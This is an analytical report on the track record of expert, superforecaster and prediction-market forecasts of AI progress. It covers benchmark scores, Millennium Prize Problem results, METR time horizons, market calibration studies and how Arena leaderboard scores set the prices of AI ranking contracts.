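About a third of the forecasters answered before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record from 55% to 71.7%. Even so, the median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it was relying on a result of 66.3% that was later corrected. The forecast was more than 12 points below the corrected result.

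The largest error on a benchmark was 20 points, on Cybench. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some people guessed from how hard the test sounded instead of how fast scores were rising. Others thought labs would not publish high hacking scores, to avoid scrutiny. People overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified for sensible reasons. Labs cared about the test, and scores on other benchmarks had often risen quickly after passing the halfway mark.

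The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave people a starting figure that included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and a more recent figure would have been about $6.4 billion. But the median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times, which would have given only $22 billion even from that figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The same people overestimated public concern about technology, forecasting more than three times the level it reached.

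People who follow AI progress for a living did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. It names only staff who agreed to be identified, so others may have done worse. Their strongest questions included Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and their weakest were ones where they had overestimated progress. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later, so believing in rapid progress wasn't enough to do well.

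### Two Millennium Prize Problems

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy groups, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Respondents forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the six unsolved problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The institute chose seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

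The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts made between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same probability as experts for 2030 (20.5% and 20.4%).

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof by an internal system that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it the same day. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had developed with the company's model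 Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day.

On a plain reading of the question, the median expert gave a probability of 10% or less to something that AI did twice, more than a year before the deadline. But under the panel's rules, the question resolves as Yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial AI help, found a solution. If people did the work with AI help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably couldn't have existed without it.

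Many forecasters had read the institute's prize rules too. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The wait was over seven years for Grigori Perelman's solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier success. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. Someone certain that AI would solve a problem in 2026 could reasonably have made the same 2027 forecast as someone who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics.

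Nobody can score the 2027 forecast yet. The question resolves Yes on a report that a solution exists, which is a looser condition than the award of a prize. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, has called the Riemann proof historic but has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize money, so the answer could still be Yes or No. If it is No, the median expert's forecast of 10% will have missed the biggest event in the question's subject but will still get a Brier score of 0.01, which is almost perfect.

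The 2030 forecast is a fairer test of what people believed about AI, because it left about three years for a solution to appear and two for the institute to wait. A forecast of 20% will score 0.64 if the answer is Yes, and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. The forecasts were low partly because people doubted the institute would act quickly, but many experts also doubted the technology. In their written explanations, they argued that today's kind of AI could apply known methods but couldn't produce the new concepts these problems needed.

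On this question, an expert in AI was a better guide than an expert in mathematics. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a rival lab about two months after that window closed. One sceptical expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

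Yet people inside OpenAI were surprised as well, though few people could have known more about its new model. The company gave the model all six problems on 1 September 2026, a week before it published the proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

In November 2025, 230 Metaculus forecasters gave a higher figure, 38%, on a different question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). They only had to judge whether AI would solve a problem before unaided people did, so their figure shouldn't be read as a better forecast of the date.

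### Coding tests and time horizons

LEAP's other short-term forecasts have also looked too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

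The panel has also forecast time horizons, a measure from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR's headline figures use a 50% success rate, but the LEAP panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon because models succeed less often on longer tasks.

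When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, so most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

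In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That figure can't be compared directly with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours, because it is for 50% success rather than 80% and comes from a new, harder set of tasks. METR also found that its horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at even a tenth of that speed after May, it would reach about 3.6 hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast is therefore very likely too low, but the November figures don't show by how much.

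### When experts expected too much

Experts also badly overestimated how much AI tools would speed up programmers in a trial METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Beforehand, machine-learning experts predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 38%, economists predicted 39%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%.

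The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes without it took about 119. The machine-learning experts had expected such a job to take 62 minutes, and their forecasts were no better than the economists'. The programmers came closer, probably because they knew how much unwritten knowledge their projects required, but they also expected AI to save time. Even after finishing, they believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

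The slowdown seems to have been temporary. In February 2026 METR published early results from a second trial with newer tools. Programmers who had returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, although both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers had avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. By November it found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those tests didn't measure time saved, but their results make a lasting slowdown hard to believe.

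The experts' forecasts were wrong for early 2025 but may have been roughly right for a year or two later. A trader who makes that kind of timing mistake can lose the whole stake, because a bet that AI will reach a milestone by June pays nothing if AI reaches it in September.

### Does the error lean one way?

Most of the large errors in forecasting AI's test scores and mathematical achievements have been underestimates. Longer-range forecasts have also shifted towards faster progress. In October 2023 Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. A single revision proves little, but if forecasts are good, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. A long run of revisions towards faster progress suggests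 that people aren't learning enough from each surprise.

These distant dates are weak evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that changing a question's wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, and that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. The resolved forecasts also overlap heavily, because scores on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad all rose with the same few improvements in language models. A dozen forecasts that missed those improvements may therefore reflect only three or four separate mistakes.

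Knowing about a bias in past forecasts is useful only if correcting for it improves the next forecast. Suppose someone had learned from the failed forecasts of 2021 and 2022 that people underestimate AI, and had added ten points to each median forecast in the 2025 survey.

| Benchmark | Error of the median forecast | Error after adding ten points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 too high | 17.1 too high |
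| Cybench | 20 too low | 10 too low |
| OSWorld | 12.6 too low | 2.6 too low |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 too low | 9.3 too high |
| Average size of error | 10.1 | 9.8 |

The correction would have barely helped overall, because it improves forecasts that were too cautious and worsens the others by about as much. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and the same correction would have helped on MATH in 2022, although it would have removed only about a quarter of the error. But how much forecasters lean toward caution depends on who they are and when they forecast, and the 2025 group had more experience of AI than most.

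Outside benchmarks and mathematics, forecasters show no clear pattern of erring in one direction. They underestimated AI revenue, but overestimated public concern about AI and how much it would help programmers. Someone who assumed that people generally underestimate AI would have been right only about revenue.

### Does technical knowledge reduce it?

The best evidence that technical experts forecast AI progress better comes from 2022, when the AI experts in the persuasion tournament were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. That difference has since mostly disappeared. On LEAP's questions about 2026, superforecasters and experts gave nearly identical answers and made the same mistakes. Superforecasters are now even the more optimistic group on time horizons, with a median date of 2028 for a model that completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success, compared with 2030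 for the experts.

Superforecasters seem to have caught up with experts by revising their views faster. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20, which left the superforecasters only slightly lower. One gap remains, on a question that can't be scored until 2029. In a survey reported by METR (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power for AI would accelerate threefold by that year, and superforecasters gave 8%.

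The type of expertise doesn't seem to matter much either. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. If technical knowledge strongly shaped forecasts, computer scientists' forecasts should have differed more from economists', regardless of which group was more accurate.

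But these panels may leave out the experts who forecast best. LEAP recruited prominent experts whom a policymaker might consult, and a highly cited professor may spend little time with the newest models or with forecasting questions. Several of the people who did best in the 2025 survey study AI progress full time and forecast regularly. Steinhardt also forecast better when he had to write down numbers and reasons than he and his colleagues had in casual conversation. Following frontier models closely probably helps when combined with forecasting practice, and a computer science degree alone probably adds little. The evidence for this comes from a handful of people, some of whom chose whether to publish their results.

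Even a trader who forecasts better than a typical superforecaster may not beat the market. In the persuasion tournament, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual participants, a far bigger gap than the one between experts and superforecasters. A market price also combines many people's opinions, so it is more like that median than like any one person's forecast.

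## Have market prices on AI been wrong in a consistent direction?

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares prices with outcomes for AI contracts alone. Large studies cover prices on other subjects, and journalists and websites happened to record some AI prices. Those AI prices include errors in both directions.

### Calibration depends on the subject

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, using 353 million trades made up to the end of 2025. The method converts each price to log-odds. A price of 80 cents means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Le then fitted the line that best links prices to outcomes:

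log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices are perfectly calibrated. A slope *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, which is the favourite–longshot bias. The intercept *a* measures error in the same direction at every price. If *a* is positive, events happen more often than their prices imply.

Le's main results concern the slope, which varies a good deal by subject and by the time left until the contract closes. The table shows the figures for Kalshi. Its last column applies the slope to a contract priced at 20 cents with more than a month left, assuming that *a* is zero.

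| Subject | Slope, 1–2 days before closing | Slope, 1 week to 1 month | Slope, over 1 month | True chance at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sport | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 21% |

Political prices were clearly the most biased. A 70-cent political contract a week before closing had about an 83% chance of paying out. The same bias appears on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sport and cryptocurrency. The smaller differences are less reliable, because Le attributes roughly half of the variation in slopes to estimation noise.

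None of the six subjects is AI. On Polymarket, technology launches are grouped with celebrity events and memes in a category called "Other", which Le left out of the comparison. Using another subject's slope for AI isn't safe either, because Le's model predicted poorly on a subject it hadn't been fitted to. Going by the table, a 20-cent long-dated AI contract is priced about right if such contracts behave like entertainment ones, but is worth 8 cents if they behave like political ones.

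A slope for AI wouldn't answer the question by itself either. If traders underrate AI progress, *a* would be positive for contracts on what AI will achieve, and if they expect new models too soon, it would be negative for contracts on release dates. Both could be true at once, and a study that pooled all AI contracts might then find an *a* close to zero.

The Princeton thesis *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026) covers 188,509 Polymarket contracts and about 1.9 million daily prices from November 2022 to December 2025. The overall slope was 1.112, which indicates a milder version of the same bias. The bias appeared in every subject and was larger when contracts had more time left to run. The abstract gives accuracy figures for sport, where prices were least accurate, and politics, where they were most accurate, but not for AI.

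Political prices were the best forecasts in the thesis but the worst calibrated in Le's study. These findings are compatible, since political prices in Le's own data had both the lowest Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, and by far the largest calibration error. Traders were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they priced both too close to 50%. A good Brier score for AI contracts therefore wouldn't rule out a bias that a simple rule could exploit.

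Dan Schwarz's analysis for Asterisk found that heavier trading made prices more accurate for contracts that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of his sample. For shorter contracts, he found no statistically significant relationship. Much of the money in AI markets goes into monthly rankings, so the millions of dollars traded on them are poor evidence that their prices are right. Schwarz didn't score AI contracts separately. He called them too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or write a policy, but that is a judgment about the usefulness of the questions, not the accuracy of their prices.

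Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that low-priced technology contracts on Polymarket lost about a fifth of their purchase price on average, which is the closest thing to a result for AI. But that average combines contracts on milestones, release dates and rankings, whose prices may be wrong in opposite directions.

### AI prices on record

A proper comparison would use every contract's price at the same times before its outcome, say 90 and 30 days, but the prices below are from whatever day somebody recorded them. Several come from *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025), a review of AI betting published at the end of that year. The first three prices are in play money.

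| Contract | Money | Chance of Yes | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gold at the maths olympiad by end of 2025 (Manifold) | Play | 81–85% | Around January 2025 | Gold-medal scores, July 2025 |
| The same contract | Play | 45% | By 12 July 2025 | As above |
| AI gold at the 2025 olympiad, stricter rules (Manifold) | Play | 43% | By early April 2025 | As above |
| AI wins olympiad gold before 2026 (Kalshi) | Real | 30% | Spring 2025 | Gold-medal scores, but outside bodies had to verify the win |
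| AI wins olympiad gold in 2026 (Polymarket) | Real | 82% | Before the contest | Perfect scores in July 2026, then a price of 15–22% |
| Grok is the best AI of 2025 (Kalshi) | Real | 35% | March 2025 | Far behind Gemini by December |
| Gemini is the best AI of 2025 (Kalshi) | Real | 58% | 28 August 2025 | Over 91% after Gemini 3 came out |
| A Chinese model ranks first | Real | Over 40% | After DeepSeek-R1's release | About 2% in December 2025 |
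| GPT-6 released by end of June 2026 | Real | 49% | December 2025 | Almost certainly No |

The table's nine rows cover fewer than nine separate events, because four rows depend on the same two announcements in July 2025 and two concern the same contest between Grok and Gemini.

### Milestones

The 2025 International Math Olympiad is the usual example of traders underrating AI. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the price fell from above 80% around January to 45% by 12 July, about a week before OpenAI announced its gold-medal result. On Kalshi, where traders bet real money, Yes was at 30 cents in the spring. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that traders on prediction markets thought a gold that year was unlikely.

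But traders had been much more confident six months earlier. Someone who believed that markets always underrate AI and bought in January at 82% gained 18 points, though the price nearly halved along the way. Someone who bought in July on the same belief gained 55 points. So the error was large for only part of the year, and it arose because traders lost their earlier confidence.

Their doubts were reasonable. In the comments on the Manifold question, one trader pointed out that AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system whose silver-medal result had pushed the price up in 2024, had made no news since. Another said OpenAI's newest models had trouble writing rigorous proofs. A third worried that a lab might aim for a high score and ignore the time limit. The price of a contract with a deadline should also drift down while nothing happens, because less time remains.

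Google's and OpenAI's models also only just reached the threshold for gold. Epoch AI judged that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If the exam had included one more hard problem, both models would probably have missed gold, and people might now cite the same 45% as evidence that traders overrate AI.

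Some bets on faster progress lost even in that month. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), another play-money question on Manifold, settled as No even though AI reached gold in July, because both labs had used experimental models that the public couldn't yet try. On Polymarket, as the first section described, Yes ended at a tenth of a cent because of the contract's wording.

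A year later the contract's wording mattered even more. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes trading at 82 cents and No at 18. In July 2026 systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, achieved perfect scores. The price of Yes then fell to between 15 and 22 cents, according to Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, because the contract had the same rules as the one for 2025. A buyer at 82 cents had been right about AI's mathematical ability but was down at least 60 cents a contract. Someone who knew nothing about AI but had seen what happened to the 2025 contract could have bought No at 18 cents and more than quadrupled their money on paper. They couldn't have bought much, since only about $6,000 had changed hands at that point.

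#### The Millennium Prize contracts

Prices on the Millennium Prize Problems also show people misjudging both the rules and the technology. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* shows Kalshi's contract prices in June 2026, about three months before AI first solved one of these problems.

| Clay Institute announces an award | Chance in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% |
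| Before 2028 | 13% |
| Before 2029 | 33% |
| Before 2030 | 38% |
| Before 2035 | 58% |

In June 2026 none of the six open problems had an accepted solution. The institute waits two years after publication before it makes an award, so even a solution published the next day could hardly have earned one before the middle of 2028. The 13% price for an award before 2028 was therefore much too high. Buying No at 87 cents would return about 15% over 18 months, or roughly 10% a year before fees, unless the institute changed its rules. In this case traders expected an award too soon, although three months later AI achieved a mathematical result that many experts had thought was years away. Such a result doesn't settle the contract, which depends on a committee making an award.

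The contracts for later dates are harder to judge. An award before 2030 is clearly more likely now than it was in June, so a trader who foresaw the September proof and paid 38 cents probably made a good purchase. But Kalshi's rules require a positive proof of the problem as originally stated and exclude counterexamples and disproofs unless the contract specifically allows them. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations for fluid motion can break down, and traders could argue about whether that counts. OpenAI has also said it won't seek the prize, according to *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. The Riemann hypothesis fits the contract's wording more clearly, but the institute may not accept a proof that relied so heavily on Claude.

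By July 2025, 173 traders on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* had put the chance at 31%. That looks too low now that AI has solved two of the problems, although the question asks for a formally accepted proof. A nearly identical question, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, had only 46 traders, who gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029. Some of the 24-point gap may reflect different dates, but with so few people betting play money, neither figure is a good guide to what the price would have been in a real-money market. The two figures could also be quoted selectively to support opposite conclusions about whether markets underrate AI.

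### Release dates and famous names

At the end of 2025, traders gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of being released by the end of June 2026. In June, people were still betting on whether GPT-5.6 would be released by the middle of the month, so the GPT-6 contract almost certainly resolved No. This fits the idea that traders expect new models too soon, perhaps because the people who bet on a launch are the most excited about it.

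Traders may also be too optimistic about dates in quantum computing. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported in June 2026 that Polymarket's traders gave a 16% chance that a quantum computer would break Bitcoin's encryption keys by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought those dates were probably too early. On climate, though, the same article found that traders were close to the experts. They gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record on Polymarket and 32% on Kalshi, while the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated 28%. If traders are too optimistic about dates, they may be so only for exciting technology.

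Bets on early launches sometimes pay off. Kubinec describes a group of users who made more than $10,000 in total by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, which led to suspicions that they had inside information. If contracts on early launches are overpriced on average, buying No on all of them should make money, but the trader on the other side will occasionally know the launch date. Whether the strategy is profitable depends on how often that happens, which can't be determined from a single price for GPT-6.

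Most of the evidence on famous names comes from Kalshi's contract on the best AI of 2025. When it opened in November 2024, traders broadly agreed that ChatGPT would win. For two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, they favoured Grok over both ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini then slowly gained ground, and traders favoured it well before the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 made Google's strength obvious.

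ChatGPT's early lead could reflect traders overpaying for the best-known chatbot, though Google is also well known, and in late 2024 OpenAI had a strong record of leading the rankings. A test for bias toward famous names has to define in advance which name counts as famous, because otherwise any favourite that loses will look like an overpriced brand.

Hype can move prices for a few hours. Raab reports that in August 2025, after GPT-5's release, Elon Musk posted repeatedly that Grok was better. The price of Grok contracts rose more than 500% within hours, then fell nearly all the way back. Musk owns the company that makes Grok, so his praise contained very little information, and the rise looks like a mistake. A study based on prices at 90 and 30 days would miss an error this brief.

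Traders also seem to have overpriced dramatic corporate events. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic a 36% chance, and OpenAI a 29% chance, of being bought by another company before the end of 2026. Kubinec took these prices as a sign that the markets may not be very rational, given what either company would cost. Anthropic instead went public in November 2026. But traders had also given OpenAI only a 24% chance of abandoning its non-profit structure, and it then restructured as a for-profit company, so anyone who bought No on every surprising headline about AI companies would have lost that bet.

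### Why these examples can't settle it

Almost any set of price charts includes some that look wrong in hindsight, even if every price was correct when traders set it. Suppose an outsider in a ranking contract starts at 10 cents, its true chance of winning, and the price moves gradually as news arrives. If the price is still correct when it reaches 35 cents, the outsider wins 35% of the time from there. Since it wins only 10% of the time overall, it must reach 35 cents in 10/35 of cases, or 29%. It loses 65% of those, so about 19% of such outsiders reach 35 cents and then lose. In a market with five of them, this should happen to about one on average. Grok's two good weeks in March 2025 are therefore no evidence of a mistake.

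The same arithmetic applies to several examples together. Grok at 35%, a Chinese model at 40% and GPT-6 at 49% all seem to have been too expensive. If those prices were exactly right and the outcomes were unrelated, all three bets would lose with this probability:

0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 ≈ 0.20

So correct prices would produce this record about one time in five. The evidence that prices have been too low is no stronger. Manifold's traders gave AI a 45% chance of winning the olympiad gold and a 31% chance of solving a Millennium problem, and it did both. Correct prices would produce that result 14% of the time if the two outcomes were independent, and more often if they are related, as they surely are. Neither record would be convincing evidence of a consistent error, even if the examples had been picked at random.

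These examples aren't a random sample. Journalists write about contracts whose prices moved a lot, and people quote old prices that look absurd in light of the outcome. They rarely write about contracts that stayed at 4 cents for three months and expired worthless, although there are probably far more of those. A trader who concludes from the olympiad and Riemann hypothesis examples that AI milestones are always underpriced is leaving out the milestones that AI missed.

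### A test that could settle it

A test first needs a trading rule fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. For example, 90 days before each deadline, a tester could put $10 on Yes in every contract on an AI milestone and $10 on No in every contract that pays if a lab releases a named model by a certain date. For rankings, the tester could put $10 on No for the company with the most users on the day the contract opens. If a contract opens too late for a 90-day price, the tester could use the price 30 days before the deadline. Someone who hasn't seen the outcomes should sort the contracts into these groups, because someone who has could easily decide that an awkward case wasn't a milestone.

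The test should include every settled AI contract on Kalshi and Polymarket, however dull or thinly traded. It should use prices that a trader could have paid and subtract fees from the returns. The Gemini 3.5 Pro contract in the first section cost 50 cents for Yes and 56 cents for No, so the midpoint for Yes was 47 cents. Using the midpoint would understate the price of each side by 3 cents.

Each contract needs two outcome records, one of how the exchange settled it and one of whether AI did what its title describes. The settlement determines the profit, but the second record is needed to show where the profit came from. For example, a profit on No in the 2026 olympiad contract would come from reading the rules, so it would not be evidence that traders overrate AI.

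A comparison group is just as important. If buying No on AI release dates earns 5%, the profit may come only from the favourite–longshot bias. The tester should apply the same rule to contracts about films or court cases with similar prices and similar time left to run. Only the difference between the two returns would be evidence of mispricing specific to AI.

Contracts that depend on the same event should count as one observation, so all the contracts on the 2025 olympiad, on every site, count once. This can change the answer drastically. When Le accounted for trades that share an outcome, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as when every trade was treated as independent. In the Princeton thesis, the same kind of correction made the bias statistically insignificant at two of the time ranges.

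With the data grouped this way, the test may not have enough observations. Schwarz found only some dozens of contracts tracking AI. Suppose a tester collects 60 unrelated outcomes at prices near 50 cents. By the standards in the second section (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real error), the smallest average error the test could reliably detect is:

2.8 × 50/√60 ≈ 18 cents

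An average error of 10 cents would be worth a lot to a trader, but this test would usually miss it. Pooling several years of contracts would make it easier to detect, though traders in 2024 and 2026 may have made different mistakes. A sensible compromise is to choose the rule using contracts that settled by the end of 2025, then test it once on those that settled in 2026.

Even a clear result would show only that prices lean one way. Finding out whether technical knowledge beats them would require dated forecasts from people who have that knowledge, and a check of whether trading on those forecasts made money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) applies this kind of test to the 2024 US elections, using forecasts from well-known polling models. A trader who believed any one of the models and bet against Kalshi's prices would have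 lost money in every group of presidential contests and roughly broken even in the Senate races.

The exception was the House of Representatives. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the vote, and the model from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight beat their prices, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.241. A trader who followed the model would have made a profit. Those contracts drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each, almost exactly the amount traded on the 2026 olympiad.

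## What does it take to price a contract on the best AI model?

The monthly contract on the best AI model settles on a public ranking by Arena, a company that publishes its ranking method. This makes the contract the easiest AI contract to price from first principles. A trader needs to know how Arena turns votes into scores, exactly what the contract pays on, and how likely the leader is to lose first place in the time left.

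### How votes become scores

Arena's scores come from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the ranking, released 100,000 of these votes. By 18 November 2026, the text leaderboard run by Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 422 models.

Ranking models by their percentage of wins would be unfair, because some models face weaker opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, to give each model a score. If model A's score is *d* points higher than model B's, then:

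P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model that leads by 5 points wins about 50.7% of comparisons, one that leads by 10 points wins about 51.4%, and one that leads by 100 points still wins only 64%.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) explains how Arena calculates the scores. Each vote becomes a row of data with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and zeros for all the others. A logistic regression then finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. It can compare two models that never appeared in the same vote, because the method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C.

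The result measures what people like in everyday chat, which can differ a lot from what a model can do. On 18 November, Arena's default ranking had no OpenAI model in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the text board since September. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model that costs twice as much to use. An engineer who knows which model is best at difficult work could easily pick the wrong one to rank first.

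### How precise the scores are

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* listed Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking at 1,502 ± 6 after about 12,000 votes, and the version without extended thinking at 1,501 ± 6 after about 13,000.

These widths are close to what a simple calculation gives. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds after *n* votes is 2/√*n*, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. The interval is therefore about ±681/√*n*, or 22 points after 1,000 votes, 12 after 3,000 and 6 after 12,500.

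The intervals matter because Kalshi's contracts use a column called Rank (UB), for "upper bound". A model's rank in that column is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. If every interval is ± 6, a model needs a lead of more than 12 points to hold first place alone. Ties became more common in July 2025 because, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a new way of weighting votes widened the intervals. The new weighting was meant to be fairer to models with few votes.

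### Style control

Voters tend to prefer long answers with plenty of headings, lists and bold text. Li and colleagues added these features to the regression, so that a model gets less credit for wins that its formatting can explain. They measure length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens (word fragments) against one of 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Length mattered far more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

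The main monthly contracts on both exchanges use the ranking with style control off, but most visitors see the ranking with it on. That is the default, according to the copy of Polymarket's rules for a 2025 contract in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December*. The gap between the top two models can also differ between the two rankings. On 22 November 2026, the default ranking had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 7 points ahead of its Gemini 4 Argon. Two days later, DeFi Rate gave Carbon an 11-point lead with style control off. A new model that writes unusually long answers should do better in the contracts' ranking than in the default one.

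### How a new model gets on the board

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits listing to models that are publicly available, or soon will be, and have at least 1,000 votes. Labs can also test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and Arena tells them the scores privately. A lab's staff may therefore know roughly where a model will rank before outside traders do.

The delay before a new model appears on Arena's text board varies. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026 and joined the board on the 27th. GPT-5.6 Sol joined Arena's board for AI agents on 13 July but didn't reach the text board until the 31st. A strong model released on the 28th of a month may therefore have no effect on that month's contract. Most new models also don't reach first place. Arena added at least 13 to the text board in September 2026, and Anthropic, the leader in August, still won the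 month.

Arena now also publishes an estimate called AutoEval. Arena trains a model on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer, and uses the predictions in place of votes. Arena's *AutoEval scores* says this produces a ranking in under an hour. In a test on more than 40 new models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their scores were more than 10 points apart, and always when they were more than 15 apart. When two models are within 5 points of each other, even human votes can't reliably show which is better.

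Polymarket's contracts don't count models that have only an AutoEval score, but traders can still see the score. It gives them a free and fairly accurate forecast of a new model's rank, so anyone who spends an evening testing the model to guess its rank is now competing with traders who have that forecast. Personal testing is most likely to add information when AutoEval gives two models nearly equal scores, but luck also affects the result most in those cases.

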